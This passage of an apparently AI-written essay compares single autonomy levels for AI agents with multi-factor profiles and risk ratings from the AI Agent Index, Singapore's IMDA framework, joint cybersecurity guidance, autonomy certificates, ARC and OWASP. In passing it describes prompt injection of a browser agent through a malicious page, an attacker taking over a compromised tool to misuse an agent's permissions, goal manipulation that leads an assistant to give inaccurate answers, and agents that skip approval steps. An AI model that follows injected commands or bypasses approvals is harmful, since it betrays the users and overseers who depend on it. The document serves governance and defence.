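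A four-axis profile would also take less work than completing all 45 fields. The fields include the price, the website and the place of incorporation, none of which affects how autonomous or general an agent is. Perhaps a dozen of the fields, on a generous count, are relevant to the four axes.

Keeping a long profile stable is harder. Staufer and colleagues kept only nine fields unchanged from the 2024 edition of the Index, so readers can compare few items directly across the two editions. The driving levels have changed much less. Agents also change, whether a level or a profile describes them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools or memory to the same model can change several grades, and they recommend reassessing agents regularly in each place where people use them. They leave open when an agent has changed enough to count as a different one and need a new profile.

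### What the single ratings showed

One of the Index's 45 fields gives each agent's autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and it produced some of the most usable findings. Browser agents run at L4 to L5, while chat assistants mostly stay between L1 and L3. Anyone who knows the scale can quickly see which kind of product to examine first, which would be hard to do by reading all 45 fields.

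The level was also useful for selecting agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a page on the survey's website, reports that 13 of the agents show "frontier levels of autonomy" and that only four of those disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. This would worry a regulator more than a general complaint about secrecy, because it concerns the agents that work with the least supervision. But the autonomy level only identifies the 13 agents, so the finding also required a separate entry on what their makers have disclosed.

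Individual products were harder to rate with one number. The Index often gives a range.

| Product | Autonomy | Why it varies or where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | Can act on websites for the user, but asks before sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | Close to a simple chatbot in planning mode; takes many steps alone in auto-approve mode |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser | L4–L5 | Carries on by itself once the user has started it |
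| HubSpot Breeze | L1–L3 in design, L5 once deployed | Customers build the agent, then events such as a change in a database set it off |

A law that applied only to products at L4 and above would cover ChatGPT Agent for some requests and not for others. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions. A regulator could avoid this problem by classifying each product at the highest level it can reach. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code would then both be at L4, and Comet and Breeze at L5.

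Governing each product by its highest level gives it a single number, but the two products at L5, Breeze and Comet, have little in common. Breeze agents mostly work on a company's own databases and internal tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. Comet works on the open web, where security researchers found in 2025 that a malicious page could secretly give it commands. The highest level may also describe a version of the product that a customer never uses. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, and a customer who kept that setting would still face the rules for L5.

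The level can even suggest a safeguard that isn't there. Feng and colleagues' scale requires an L5 agent to have an emergency off-switch. Staufer and colleagues list HubSpot Breeze among four agents that act autonomously without any documented way for the user to stop them. Someone who trusted the definition would assume that the switch existed, but could learn to ask about it by reading the Index's separate field for emergency stops.

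Rating each mode separately would remove most of the ranges, but ChatGPT Agent would then have a short list of levels instead of one.

### What official guidance weighs

Governments have started to advise companies on agents, and two prominent examples ask companies to weigh several factors. Singapore published its framework first. The country's minister for digital development announced it at the World Economic Forum in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and communications technology. It dates from May, with a further update in June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

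IMDA says that the risk of an agent's actions depends on what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how autonomous it is. Baker McKenzie's legal summary of IMDA's framework, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), also lists access to sensitive data, and Mondaq's summary, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, adds how much error the field of work can tolerate. The May version of the framework added the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' products. A firm should therefore consider at least seven factors for each use of an agent.

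The framework makes this easier by putting some of the factors in plain terms. It separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things it can do. The calculator agent and the toolbox agent illustrate this distinction. To describe the action-space, a company asks whether the agent can reach only a sealed-off test area, the company's own systems or outside services, and whether it can change what it finds or only read it. To describe autonomy, the company looks at how tightly the instructions constrain the agent and how much people are involved. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, and cites the scale of Feng and colleagues as its source.

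The framework's executive summary names the main factors but sets no score at which a duty begins. It tells organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is irreversible or high-stakes. In one example, an agent must stop before making a payment above "a predefined amount". The company chooses the amount, so a hospital and a toy shop could both follow the advice with very different limits.

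The standard for showing compliance is correspondingly loose. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that had to defend itself could produce its risk assessment for the particular use, a list of the agent's permissions and a log of the agent's actions. It could also show how often its staff overrode the agent and how long they took to respond, both of which IMDA now suggests monitoring. If staff approved 5,000 requests in a row in about a second each, they were hardly overseeing the agent, even though it needed their approval.

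Cybersecurity agencies approach the matter from the attacker's side. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The result, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), groups the risks under five headings:

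- privilege, meaning what the agent has permission to do
- design and configuration
- behaviour, including shortcuts that the developers did not foresee
- structure, meaning the connections between agents, tools and outside services
- accountability.

These headings sort the ways a deployment can go wrong, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's axes grade agents. Privilege comes first, and one of the guidance's invented cases shows why. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Rating the agent's autonomy would not have revealed the danger, which came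 from giving it more access than it needed.

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. In Kaplow's terms these are standards, because companies can disagree about what counts as "low-risk" or "broad". The agencies also want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. A company would probably show that it had followed the advice with the same kinds of records it keeps for other software, such as access permissions, monitoring results and staff responses to incidents.

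Defenders of a single level can fairly complain that neither text gives a company a threshold as clear as "Level 3 or above". Both leave the hardest judgements to the organisation. A regulator could add sharper thresholds and still keep the separate factors, for example by requiring approval for every irreversible payment over $10,000. It is still largely a guess whether companies would apply such rules consistently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and classified only one as empirical.

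### Collecting, deciding and explaining

The complaint that profiles are too complex covers three kinds of work, often done by different people. Suppose a shop is considering an agent that refunds customers. An engineer has to collect the facts: which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can pay out, who approves the payments, and whether the shop can get the money back. A manager has to decide whether to allow it. Someone then has to explain the decision to the team that wanted the agent, and perhaps to an insurer.

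A single autonomy level saves less assessment work than it seems to. To call the agent L4, the engineer must still find out which refunds need approval and whether a different mode changes the answer. She can skip the questions about accounts and amounts, but the shop's possible losses depend on those too. If nobody asks them beforehand, the shop may learn the answers only after it loses money. Skipping questions is a real saving only when the answers vary little from case to case. Every car under NHTSA's reporting order is a heavy vehicle on a public road, so an official already knows roughly what harm it could do. AI agents vary more, from programs that can change nothing outside a simulation to ones that can empty an account.

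Checking three numbers against thresholds takes only slightly longer than checking one. Most of the deciding happens earlier, when someone writes the rule and has to settle how much supervision an agent needs for a given level of access, which people can disagree about for a long time. A rule based only on autonomy avoids this disagreement by giving access no weight. That is also a fairly extreme decision about access, but it is easy to overlook because nobody had to argue for it. The shop could still reasonably adopt such a rule for a few months if the alternative were to have no rule while the managers argued.

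Levels are most useful for communication. A rule such as "Agents at L5 need a director's signature" fits in an email, and anyone can look up what L5 means. The finding about browser agents likewise covered a whole market in a single line. A profile takes more words, but people in the hurricane experiment benefited from three separate ratings, so a manager can probably handle three or four.

The advantage shrinks when the company has to explain why it turned down a request. If the shop tells the team only that its agent was at L5 and the limit is L4, the team can apply again after adding an approval prompt that nobody reads. If the manager instead says that the agent could refund any amount and that the shop could not recover the money, the explanation is one sentence longer, but the team knows to cap the refunds.

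## Can one number be kept on top of a profile?

A company could put a single level, such as "L4", at the top of an agent's record for quick reference and keep the profile's separate ratings underneath for whoever sets the permissions or answers to the insurer. SAE takes a similar approach for cars, pairing each level with an operational design domain.

Several groups have proposed ways to do this for agents. Some attach conditions to the level, some give each kind of action its own level, and others make the level one input to a broader risk rating.

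### A level that holds only under stated conditions

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. An independent body would issue it, perhaps a government agency, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, so developers could check it before combining agents. For example, a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or debug it.

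A developer who wants a certificate submits a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", which resembles the safety cases engineers write to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The autonomy case sets out what the agent must do to count as a level such as L3, the evidence that it does so, and the conditions in which that evidence applies. The certifying body then runs its own tests. If the agent doesn't behave as the case describes, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

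The certificate is a promise that the agent will not exceed its level, which is hard to establish by testing. Suppose an L4 agent must ask before it pays anyone, and it asks in all 300 test payments. An agent that skips the request 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, and over 10,000 real payments it would make about 100 without approval. The certifying body can be more confident if ordinary software outside the model blocks every payment until somebody approves it, because an inspector can check that software directly.

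Feng and colleagues suggest choosing or checking the level for an autonomy case with their "assisted evaluation", a test in which a user gives the agent more and more help. The user, who can be a person or another AI agent, logs each intervention, and the testers work out the level from the log. Finding that an agent is at L1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

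An agent's level depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose an agent that processes insurance claims succeeds on 72% of tasks alone, 85% when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 94% when the user also gives advice. The agent is at L3 if the required rate is 90%, L4 if it is 80%, and L5 if it is 70%. A developer who wanted a low level could therefore ask for a higher required rate and appear responsible.

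The test also finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate limits what the agent may do without its user.

A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, for example if the agent gains a tool that edits a database or moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then submit an updated agent and case, although a minor change could go through faster. It is less clear what should happen when a customer connects a new tool without telling the developer.

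The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) avoids this difficulty by proposing that the organisation using an agent keep an up-to-date record for each deployment. The record covers the agent's scope, permissions and controls, the evidence behind them, the people accountable, and when to reauthorise the agent. It also separates autonomy (how far the agent decides how to pursue an objective) from authority (what the agent is allowed to do).

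### A level for each kind of action

A certificate for "L4 with these tools" still gives one level to everything the agent does with them. Simple security scales have the same weakness. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes. The lowest covers read-only systems that people start. Huang, in an article also called *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that this kind of scheme doesn't clearly distinguish between an agent that can write but needs approval and one that can only read but runs alone.

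The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead uses a grid of nine cells, with what the agent can do with data on one axis and how closely people oversee it on the other. The paper also maps AWS's four scopes to the grid, so a company could keep using the scope numbers in conversation while its security staff worked from the cells.

Security specialist Lenny Zeltser divides an agent's actions more finely, into five classes, in his Security Autonomy Matrix (2026). He introduces it in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The matrix has a row for each security task in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

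| Class | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|
| Read | Changes nothing, but may expose data |
| Write | May be recoverable, at a cost |
| Send | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Spend | The budget may be gone before anyone notices |
| Delete | The loss may be permanent |

The company then gives each class its own level.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work |
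| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends an action and a person carries it out |
| L2, Supervised | The AI acts once a person has approved the action |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The AI acts and a person audits it afterwards |

Zeltser's level numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. At their L4 the user approves consequential actions, while at Zeltser's L4 nobody approves anything beforehand.

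Zeltser sets the level by weighing how far the damage from a mistake could spread against how quickly someone could undo it. An agent might start at L2 and move up if its record is good. The company decides in advance what would move it back down, such as the agent removing two legitimate emails in a quarter. Every permission has an end date, and a significant change to the model requires a new decision, because the agent earned its record with the previous model.

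On this view, customers grant autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as something developers design. In *Trust, Then Autonomy*, a talk about security products, bfilar (2026) also treats autonomy as something customers grant, and would ask of any system "what has it earned the right to do?" The two views are compatible, since a certificate could set a maximum level and each customer could choose a lower one.

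### One headline for a mailbox agent

Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. It reads every mailbox without supervision, which is L4, but a person must approve each deletion, which is L2. A company that wanted a single overall level could use the highest level of any action, the lowest, or the level of the most harmful action. The table applies each rule to this agent and to three invented variants, treating deletion as the most harmful action.

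| Agent | Reading | Deleting | Highest | Lowest | Most harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser's example | L4 | L2 | L4 | L2 | L2 |
| No approvals | L4 | L4 | L4 | L4 | L4 |
| Approval for everything | L2 | L2 | L2 | L2 | L2 |
| Approval only to read | L2 | L4 | L4 | L2 | L4 |

Under the highest-level rule, Zeltser's agent gets the same headline number as one that deletes emails without asking. A cautious manager might needlessly reject Zeltser's agent. A manager who had seen several harmless L4 agents might wrongly accept the one that deletes emails without asking.

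The lowest-level rule puts it at L2, along with an agent that needs approval even to open a mailbox. Employees would probably want to know that software was reading all their email unsupervised, and the headline wouldn't show that. The rule is also easy to exploit. The agent in the last row deletes emails without approval but still gets L2, so a vendor could lower any agent's headline by adding an approval step to something trivial.

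Using the most harmful action guards against that trick, but somebody has to decide which one that is. A law firm might fear a leak of its clients' emails more than the loss of a few messages. The level for reading would then apply, and the same agent would be at L4.

The headline can also rise when the company makes the agent safer. Zeltser suggests moving suspicious emails to a quarantine, where an administrator can restore them, so that the agent can handle routine removals itself. Removal might then be at L3, and reading, at L4, might become the most harmful action. The headline would rise from L2 to L4, even though a wrongly removed email would no longer be lost for good.

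The highest level is probably the best of the three for a legal threshold, because no action can then be more autonomous than the headline level. A range like those in the AI Agent Index would give L2–L4, but readers couldn't tell which action was L2 and which was L4. "Reads alone, asks before deleting" is clearer than any of these and takes five words. A headline level saves more effort when a company has dozens of agents, each with several kinds of action.

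### A level inside a risk rating

Other schemes use autonomy as one ingredient in a rating of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* starts with the level on Feng and colleagues' scale, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, the scope of its decisions, and how far its actions feed into one another
- what it may do, how many systems it reaches, and how many people a failure could affect
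- its memory, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and its control over other agents
- how sensitive its data is, what it could infer by combining data, and how data could leave.

These produce one of three tiers.

| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; L3 or L4 tips a borderline case into this tier | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch |
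| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, perhaps board approval |

The average never affects the tier, because if any dimension scores 2, the agent is already in Tier 2 or above, and if none does, the average is exactly 1. ARC is designed so that the worst score sets the tier, on the principle that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out a high-risk one. This is sensible for safety, and it also avoids the problem of averaging ordinal scores.

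But under this rule, the tiers do little to distinguish agents. Of the seven typical agents that ARC rates as examples, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. An autocomplete tool for programmers ends up in Tier 2, although ARC elsewhere expects such tools to be in Tier 1. A tool that only advises people is in Tier 3 because it handles sensitive data. An autonomous agent with top scores on four dimensions is in the same tier. The tier doesn't show that the first mainly needs better data protection and the second needs closer supervision.

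The autonomy level hardly matters to the result either. Both L5 examples also score 3 on other dimensions, so all seven agents would stay in the same tiers if ARC ignored the level. The mailbox agent would be in Tier 3 because permanent deletion scores 3 for reversibility, whether or not a person approves it. Switching to quarantine would remove that score, but an agent that covered the whole company's email would probably stay in Tier 3 because a failure could affect everyone.

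The scores beneath the tier do let readers check it. ARC puts agents that make purchases and payments in Tier 2, with a score of 1 for what they may do. But under ARC's own definitions, a 1 is for systems that only read or advise, and full authority over transactions is a 3. By those definitions, an agent that can complete payments belongs in Tier 3, but a reader who saw only "Tier 2" couldn't spot the discrepancy.

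OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, rates individual vulnerabilities in agents instead of whole agents. It starts with the flaw's ordinary severity score, from 0 to 10, on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, CVSS. An assessor then scores ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy is one of them, and the others include its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. Two formulas combine the results:

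uplift = (10 − severity) × (sum of the ten properties / 10) × threat

final score = (severity + uplift) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's severity is only 2.1, but the ten properties add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1, which counts as high. Autonomy contributes 0.5 to the 6.5. If a person approved everything the assistant did, its contribution would fall to 0 and the final score to 6.7, which counts as medium. Autonomy makes little difference when the underlying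 flaw is already severe. In another example the severity is 9.4, and removing the agent's autonomy would leave the final score at 9.9.

OWASP reports the final score as a single number and makes recording the inputs optional. This is a mistake, because the right response depends on the inputs. For the assistant, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, since most of the score comes from the agent's properties. A flaw with a severity of 7.1 in software with none of the ten properties would also score 7.1, but the right response would be to fix the flaw.

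The score also depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. OWASP tells users not to average scores from different flaws because the scores are ordinal, but its own formula adds up ten ordinal ratings. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, a value OWASP calls provisional, so even the worst flaw scores at most 6.7 and stays out of the high band. An article on DEV Community, where programmers publish explanations, gives what appears to be an earlier formula, which averaged the flaw's severity with the agent's properties and would have scored the same assistant at about 4.3.

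### Will readers stop at the number?

The main objection to all these schemes is that people will use the headline and ignore everything under it. The driving levels give some reason to expect this, because people quote them without the operational design domain, and the Law Commissions found that readers tended to consult SAE's charts instead of the full document. Sellers may add to the problem, as bfilar complains that security companies call products "autonomous" when a person is still involved in every action.

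The hurricane experiment is more encouraging, because the overall category evidently didn't stop people from using the separate ratings. But those ratings were in the warning itself, and people who clicked for more information did slightly worse. A headline level is therefore more likely to work with its conditions next to it, as in "L4 for reading, L2 for deleting", than with them in a linked document.

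Defenders of the middle position can also reply that a law needs only officials, not every reader, to look at the conditions. Suppose a rule lets a company connect an agent to its payroll system only if the agent has a current certificate at L3 or below for the tools it is using. An official can check the certificate's date, level and list of tools without deciding what is reasonable. The rule is still a bright line, and the certifying body makes the hard judgement, much as the minister does under the British scheme for self-driving cars.

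This reply works for a payroll system because checking is somebody's job. It helps much less when a user sees "L3" on a product page and assumes the level still applies after she connects her bank account. Frequent changes would also cause trouble for officials. If an agent gains a new tool every few weeks, its certificate will often be out of date, and the company will have to keep disconnecting the agent or start ignoring the rule.

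### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that organisations use any of these schemes. Autonomy certificates are only a proposal, although other groups have adopted the levels behind them. Zeltser offers his matrix for people to try and asks for feedback. ARC has an interactive version and invites organisations to adopt it, but its seven ratings describe typical agents rather than systems anyone has assessed.

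OWASP's scoring system has more institutional support. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) reports that OWASP released this version in March 2026 in collaboration with other security projects. The document mentions unnamed organisations that have used the system over several rounds of assessment, but says the project still needs data from real deployments to calibrate the value for strong safeguards.

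The consulting firm Accenture has the closest thing to a headline level on a real product. According to its *Agent Gallery*, its certified agents come with an autonomy label from 1 to 5, which customers can use to help work out an agent's risk tier under the EU AI Act. The agents also come with logs that customers can use for the Act's paperwork, so customers get some detail as well as the label. This is the company's description of its own product, and it doesn't show whether customers read the logs or just the label.
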